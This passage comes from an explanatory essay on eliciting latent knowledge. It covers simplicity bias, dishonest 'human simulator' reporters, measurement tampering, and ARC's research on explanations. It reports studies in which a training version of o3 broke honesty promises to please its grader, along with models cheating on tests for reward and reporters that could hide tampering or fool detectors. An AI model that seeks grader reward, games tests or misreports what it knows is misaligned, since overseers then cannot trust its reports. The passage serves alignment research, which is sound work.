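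They gave a network random parameters 100 million times, without training it, and recorded the function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity K with a Lempel-Ziv method, which scores a string by how well its repeated patterns let one compress it. In simplified form, they found that

P(f) ≈ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᶠ⁾

so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of a function. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, and the two effects roughly cancel. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity, although there are vastly more complex functions.

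Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other half. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

To check whether the preference for simplicity was responsible, they weakened it by initializing the networks with more widely spread parameters. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. These networks made many more mistakes on simple targets.

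The result bears directly on ties. If two functions fit the training data perfectly, the data give no reason to change their relative probabilities, so

P(translator | data) ÷ P(simulator | data) = P(translator) ÷ P(simulator)

If the formula above holds, a simulator that is 10 bits simpler than the translator is about 1,000 times as likely. This calculation assumes random parameters, but *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, cites a comparison in which gradient descent found functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling does.

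A network that behaves this way doesn't always produce the simplest model, though. Suppose there is one simulator and there are 2,000 different honest translators, each 10 bits more complex. Each translator is about a thousandth as likely as the simulator, but together they are about twice as likely. The admissibility condition compares only the best model of each kind, so it can give a different answer. (A breaker may of course describe many simulators as well.)

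The networks with the strong bias usually learned a function simpler than the target. If honest answers require a complicated function, a preference for simplicity may make a network less likely to learn it.

### What the complexity measure leaves out

A Lempel-Ziv score measures how well a function's outputs compress by repetition, so it can be high even when a short program generates them. The digits of π, for example, hardly compress this way. The breaker's counterexample with a vast predictor and a few short laws depends on this difference between the length of a program and the complexity of its output. The Game of Life's rules take only 18 bits, but they can generate grids that Lempel-Ziv would score as complex. A network that favours low Lempel-Ziv scores therefore does not necessarily favour a reporter that contains such a short program.

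Counting parameters would be a worse guide to what networks learn. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the data.

The bias is harder to test in larger networks. The 2023 version of the paper includes experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Weakening the bias again led to more mistakes. However, Mingard and colleagues had to use a different measure of complexity, based on the density of the boundaries between a network's categories, and they could not repeat the full probability calculation because the networks were too large.

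The journal's reviewers disagreed about how much can be concluded from the small networks. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the setting "extremely unrealistic" and said the title should have mentioned only networks of that size. The authors answered that much wider networks give similar results, and compared their approach to the simplified models physicists use to understand magnets. Two other reviewers eventually recommended publication.

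The reply is reasonable for small classifiers, but a reporter usually starts from a trained model that already represents people, objects and language, so the relevant length is that of what training has to add to the model. The experiments started from random parameters, so they don't measure this. Mingard and colleagues also write that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

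### Why ordinary training barely charges for time

Ordinary training has no comparable bias toward speed. Two reporters with the same architecture take about the same time to run whatever they compute, so gradient descent does not favor the one whose method needs fewer steps.

The architecture limits computation time but does not penalize using more of it within that limit. In the earlier example of circuit depth, the translator needed 21 rounds of parallel work and the simulator needed 1,000 steps in sequence. If each layer performs one round, a 100-layer network could contain the translator, provided its layers are wide enough, but not the simulator. A simulator that needed only 90 rounds would fit, and training would not penalize it for needing 69 more rounds than the translator.

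Language models that write out their reasoning can take more steps by writing more. Developers can add an explicit speed penalty based on the length of this reasoning, but it covers only the steps the model writes down. A judge therefore shouldn't use running time to predict what ordinary training will produce unless the builder has added such a penalty.

### Early experiments on truth and labels

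To test whether a reporter gives the truth or the labeller's belief, researchers need questions where the two differ and where the researchers know the truth. Several groups built such tests in 2023.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. They also trained linear probes, which are very simple reporters that take a weighted sum of a model's internal values. The truth and the model's answer always agree on Alice's prompts, so a probe trained only on those prompts could learn to report either.

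The probes mostly reported the truth on Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in performance between the two contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The probes worked especially well in middle layers, which fits ARC's suggestion to prefer reporters that read a predictor's earlier values. But translation was easy in these models because a weighted sum was enough to find the truth, while the breaker's counterexamples concern predictors in which translation takes far more computation.

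*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, is closer to the SmartVault. Its four text datasets include cases where every measurement indicates a good outcome, either because the outcome occurred or because something tampered with the measurements. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets but could still be improved.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. The labels contained many mistakes, so a perfect copy of the weaker model would have had the lowest training loss, but GPT-4 did better than the weaker model. With an extra loss term that let it disagree confidently with the labels, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This is some evidence that a network doesn't always learn to imitate the source of its labels,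 even when imitation would give the lowest loss.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Researchers planted the mistakes in all three of these tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a related behaviour that arose during the training of OpenAI's model o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

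A reward-seeker can behave exactly as its developers intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task with code written only to pass the tests, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice. An honest model wouldn't cheat either, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to the training questions.

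Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They train a second copy on documents that reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what each authority wants, not how an AI behaves. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens (pieces of text).

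The researchers need both authorities in the documents because, in early trials with only one, models often inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing, and the researchers couldn't tell whom the models were trying to please. They also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it identified the right authority each time.

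They report most of their results in log-odds, where a rate r becomes ln(r ÷ (1 − r)). The size of the effect is then

gap = log-odds of a behaviour if the grader wants it − log-odds if the grader opposes it

In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
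|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late version depends much more than the earlier one on what it believes the grader wants. The training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

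Tests of coding style support the same conclusion. Across 14 evaluations, the average gap grew during training when the grader disagreed with another authority, but changed little when two other authorities disagreed. In a separate test, models trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b.

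The effect doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find it. This single negative result counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model follow its grader, but it doesn't undermine the findings about o3.

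### How close this comes to the two reporters

The o3 experiments show that training can strengthen a tendency to serve the grader over the developers, but not that o3 would hide what it knows about a diamond. The documents changed beliefs about what the grader wants, whereas a human simulator answers according to what a person believes. A model might care about its grader's preferences and still report facts honestly.

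The cause of the change is also unclear. If graders sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, a model that follows the graders has a lower loss than an honest one, which would explain the result without a preference for simplicity. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of L from that of R in the admissibility condition. They also didn't vary a penalty on length or running time.

A closer test could use the same method on a fact that the model knows. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that the labellers believe the fact and another that they think it is false. If the copies' answers changed to match those beliefs, the model would be acting like a human simulator. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on the forum LessWrong, a co-author suggests using the method to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear,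 but adds that the team did little to explore such uses.

### When training favours the grader

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines why a behaviour becomes more common during reinforcement learning. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In the paper's toy example, the reward depends on the hidden quality of an action and not on the trait. The trait still becomes more common if it tends to accompany high quality, and less common if it tends to accompany poor quality.

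Suppose 10 percent of a reporter's answers come from simulating the labeller and 90 percent are honest. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. With perfect labels, both kinds earn 1 and the shares stay the same. If the labellers make predictable mistakes on 2 percent of questions, honest answers earn an average of 0.98 while simulated answers still earn 1, and the simulated answers make up half of the total after about 109 rounds.

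Whether a trait spreads in training also depends on how often the model displays it at the start. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* notes that a trait can't spread if none of the model's actions display it, even if it would go with a higher reward. A bad reporter can therefore be admissible and still never appear, because training has nothing to reinforce. The same is true of a good reporter, so this doesn't favour the builder or the breaker.

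Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that spread a trait. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative. The framework's measurements give researchers a common way to compare and test these arguments.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to show how this could happen. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that rely on skills specific to that task:

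expected reward = p × (average reward when seeking reward) + (1 − p) × (average reward otherwise)

Here p is the share of attempts that seek reward. If reward-seeking earns more at first than task-specific skills do, and only reward-seeking carries over to other tasks, then practice on each task strengthens reward-seeking on all the others. With enough tasks, even a very small p can grow large, though a smaller starting p requires more tasks. The post calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic.

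Varied questions could similarly help the human simulator, since it uses one model of a person for every kind of question. But honest methods can also be general. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. If one method of translation worked for many concepts, more varied questions could also help the translator.

Speed is only a side issue in this work. A footnote to *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking always increases reward, leaving aside penalties on the length of a model's written reasoning. Such a penalty might discourage a model from reasoning about its grader, but it might also lead the model to do the same reasoning without writing it down.

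### What experiments can settle

Suppose researchers train 300 reporters in separate runs and find that all are honest. If 1 percent of such runs produced a dishonest reporter, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be only about 5 percent. The true rate is therefore probably below 1 percent for similar predictors and similar data. A breaker can accept this and still win under the worst-case rule by describing a predictor unlike those used in the 300 runs.

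A builder may object that a counterexample no experiment can refute has little to do with real AI systems. The breaker can answer that the worst-case rule exists because future predictors may differ from any that researchers can test today. Both points are fair, but much of the disagreement is about narrower assumptions that can be tested now.

Researchers can check, for example, whether the shortest working translator gets longer as predictors grow, or whether harder training questions slow a simulator down more than a translator. The breaker's world would look less typical if translators stayed short over a wide range of predictors, and more typical if they grew quickly. A failed search for a short translator would be weaker evidence, because a better search might find one.

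A positive result can help the breaker more than a negative result can help the builder. A single trained model that reports the labeller's belief while representing the truth would show that the failure happens in practice. The late version of o3 comes close to this for a grader's preferences. Olmo 3 shows that the tendency isn't universal, which matters for estimating risk but doesn't remove the counterexample.

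Experiments can still help a builder who states an assumption, as Christiano's version of the game allows. The builder could limit the strategy to predictors in which a linear probe can find the relevant facts, and cite the quirky models as evidence that such predictors exist. The breaker would then have to find one of those predictors on which the strategy fails, and the developers would have to check that a linear probe can find the relevant facts in their own predictor.

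## What a builder can still do with a penalty that only partly works

No penalty so far selects the direct translator in every world, but several select it in some worlds or at least put the human simulator at a disadvantage. Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways to use such a penalty.

### Train many reporters and act on any warning

If Christiano and colleagues were given a powerful AI system with little time to prepare, they would attach many reporters to the same predictor and train each with a different mix of penalties. They would treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter flagged it for tampering.

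They don't take a majority vote, because they expect most of the mistakes to go in the same direction. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably doing something like human simulation, so it misses the tampering that people would miss. It has no particular tendency to report a theft that the footage hides. If 19 reporters answer that the diamond is safe and one answers that a screen is hiding an empty pedestal, the one that disagrees is probably translating.

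Adding another human simulator to the group therefore uses some computation but does little other harm, so the builder can try several penalties without knowing which is right. In the earlier example, the simulator had the lower total at a penalty of 0.00001 bits per step, and the translator had the lower total at 0.0001. A builder who trains one reporter at each rate gets an honest one in that world. Christiano and colleagues would also vary the architecture, the definition of complexity and the data. Some reporters would learn from unusually careful labels, and others from questions chosen to be hard for a simulator.

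Each theft needs only one honest reporter to detect it, and different reporters can detect different thefts. If each of ten reporters independently has a 20 percent chance of detecting a given theft, at least one detects it about 89 percent of the time. If all ten miss the same thefts for the same reason, the chance stays at 20 percent.

The breaker needs a single world in which every reporter in the group fails. The contest's hard world combines the features that defeat each penalty separately. If such a world is possible, the whole group can fail there. Christiano and colleagues suggest using a group of reporters only as practical advice.

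The argument also fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others. The contest's random reporter, which picks one of the worlds a person would consider possible, would do well on a reward for disagreement, but its warnings would be uninformative. Even rare false alarms add up. If 20 reporters each independently give a baseless warning on 1 percent of plans, the developers reject about 18 percent of harmless plans.

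Christiano and colleagues think these methods could plausibly work in practice for predictors that resemble a large Bayes net. They think the methods would almost certainly fail for large enough models that do their own optimization, for example by training smaller models while making a forecast.

### Extract the translator from a dishonest reporter

A penalty might also be useful if its best-scoring reporter is dishonest but contains a direct translator. The penalty on using the predictor's late values nearly met this condition. The counterexample to it was a reporter that follows events as an honest one would, but stops early if it can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe.

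In the ripping-screen example, assumed here to be typical of the training data, the translator needed about 1.1 trillion steps, including the predictor's, and the human simulator needed about ten trillion. The shortcut for frozen cameras saved an average of four billion steps, so the penalty favors a translator with the shortcut over a plain one.

A builder who knows about the shortcut can attach it to every candidate and let training find only the rest of the reporter. With the shortcut attached, the translator averages about 1.096 trillion steps, while the simulator still needs close to ten trillion because the shortcut rarely applies, so training finds the translator. The builder then removes the shortcut and keeps the plain translator, even though it would have lost to the version with the shortcut.

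The builder won't know all the shortcuts in advance, because they are likely to depend on details of the predictor, the human's model and the training data. Suppose a second shortcut, which nobody has thought of, saves another two billion steps. Training then finds a translator with the second shortcut built in, and removing the first one leaves a reporter that is still dishonest.

Christiano and colleagues hope that imitative generalization could deal with unknown shortcuts. Earlier, it searched for information that would help people predict the footage, but here it would search for information that helps people, assisted by AI, get the best possible score under the penalty. That information might include a translation and a collection of shortcuts. When the developers want real answers, they ask the same people to use that information to answer as accurately as they can instead of trying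 to score well.

This requires the search to be at least as good as ordinary gradient descent at finding strategies that score well. A weaker search might end with a strategy that contains no translator, because the argument is only that the *best* strategies contain one. Christiano and colleagues think people's existing knowledge ought to help the search, but the search also has to put every shortcut into a form that people can use, which may be harder than building the shortcuts directly into a reporter.

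### Ask why a reporter is consistent

The idea that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021 starts from why a reporter's answers fit people's beliefs, rather than from its size or running time. People believe, for example, that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. Both reporters give answers that fit this belief. The translator's answers fit because they reveal some internal structure in the predictor that makes diamonds stay put, while the human simulator's fit because it searches for a story consistent with both the footage and people's beliefs.

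Christiano and colleagues use "reason" to mean, roughly, a way of checking that the answers will agree. The crudest way is to run the predictor and reporter on many inputs and see whether they do. But suppose one neuron represents the diamond's presence at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a large weight connects them. Anyone who finds that weight can see why the answers agree without running the whole model.

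Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first neuron adds 10 to the second neuron's input when the first is on, and that the second turns on if its total input is above 5. The sum of the second neuron's other inputs averages 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The second neuron then stays off only if the other inputs add up to −5 or less. If their sum follows a bell curve, this happens about 0.6 percent of the time, so a diamond present at minute 10 is still present at minute 11 in about 99.4 percent of cases. With a standard deviation of 10, the figure would be about 69 percent. The explanation therefore has to include both the weight and the typical size of the other inputs, and that size may need its own explanation.

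The simulator's answers can be explained without any such link between the predictor's neurons. The simulator's search rejects stories in which diamonds vanish for no reason, so its answers would fit people's beliefs about diamonds even if it had matched nothing in the predictor to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues say this search might "explain away" the simulator's consistency, in which case the consistency would be little evidence that the answers are right.

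They put this in terms of a hypothesis H, that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same world and the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. The builder would compare how likely a given reason is if H is true with how likely it is for a random reporter:

odds of H afterwards = odds of H beforehand × P(reason | H) ÷ P(reason | random reporter)

Suppose the odds of H start at one in a million, and a reporter's answers fit 30 unrelated beliefs. If a correct match would always fit each belief and a random one would fit it half the time, the likelihood ratio is 2³⁰, or about a billion, which raises the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of H. But if the reporter's own search guarantees all 30 fits, they are just as likely without a correct match, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at one in a million.

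Christiano and colleagues also consider preferring the reporter with the simplest reason, or one whose reason lies in the predictor instead of the reporter. They hope the translator's reason would be simpler, because the simulator's has to explain both why the footage contains the patterns people expect and why the search turns these into consistent answers. A breaker could reply that when translation is very long, even the translator's reason may be long. The version with H doesn't depend on which reason is shorter, but nobody had defined a "reason" precisely enough to calculate the two probabilities.

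### From reasons to the Matching Sampling Principle

In later research, ARC tries to supply that definition. It starts from the belief that striking patterns have explanations, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of the digits of π. If 11 percent of them were 3s instead of 10 percent, there ought to be an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

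Such explanations are called heuristic arguments. They may assume two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, whereas a proof would have to establish independence. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining formal verification with the study of networks' inner workings, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language. It describes provable guarantees as unworkable for large networks in the long run.

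The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped to use such explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, its test of whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. By 2026 this work was mostly on hold. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to turn the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on the narrower question of how well an explanation can predict a network's average output. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the Matching Sampling Principle, the conjecture that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same time.

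Let M(c, x) be the network's output for a context c and a random input x. For a given c, let μ(c) be the average output over all x, and V(c) the variance. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every network with that architecture has an explanation about as long as its list of parameters or shorter. Given the explanation, G runs in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, and

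average over c of (G(c) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of V(c)

If ε is 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its average squared error is at most a ten-thousandth of the average variance, which random sampling also achieves with 10,000 runs. The contexts prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, because the explanation is too short to list an answer for every context.

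G must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0. G then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but G has to answer about 0.0001 unless the explanation gives a structural reason why the other outputs should also be 1. This restriction could matter for the two reporters, because their agreement on the training questions is no evidence that they agree elsewhere.

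In an example from the same source, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows this structure can instead estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

### What ARC has shown so far

The clearest results concern networks with random weights, before any training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next. Its method starts with a statistical summary of all the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates the corresponding summary for each layer in turn, without ever running the network on an input.

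The method is provably faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width when the activation functions are polynomials, the number of layers is fixed, and the error is small enough. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method is especially good at rare events. With the computation needed to draw 5,695 samples, its typical error was below 30 percent for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Sampling would usually have missed such events.

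These networks haven't learned anything, so they contain neither a translator nor a simulator. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, a few complicated relationships between neurons can matter a lot, and the current method may leave them out. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer.

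In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon through training. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 percent.

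### Whether this still relies on simplicity or speed

The Matching Sampling Principle limits the explanation's length and the estimator's running time, but it doesn't use either to choose between reporters. The length limit grows with the system being explained, so a longer translator is allowed a longer explanation. If a 3,000-bit predictor has a 60,000-bit translator, an explanation of the two together can be about 63,000 bits long. The breaker therefore can't defeat the principle just by making the translator longer.

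The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses simplicity again when it tries to say what an explanation looks like. Its current best guess is that compression reveals structure. Kolmogorov complexity alone isn't enough, because the shortest program that produces a random string is long, even though the string has hardly any structure. ARC therefore also considers sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string looks like a typical member.

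Running time matters here too. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set, can be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the network from this description requires repeating the training. A useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, trading length against time much as Levin's Kt does.

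ARC also wants to build the explanation during training, because a finished network's structure might be hidden, as the human models were in the contest's scrambled simulators. An observer might then record each piece of structure as it appears.

Even a perfect estimator would leave part of the original problem open. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to estimate how often a detector would classify a model's output as catastrophic, then train the model to make this rarer. If the detector judges the SmartVault's footage as a person would, the estimate measures how often a person would see a theft, which may differ from how often one happens. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and treats this as a separate issue. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help define training losses by what causes a pattern, which is close to the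 2021 idea of reasons. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks the main bottleneck is finding explanations at all.
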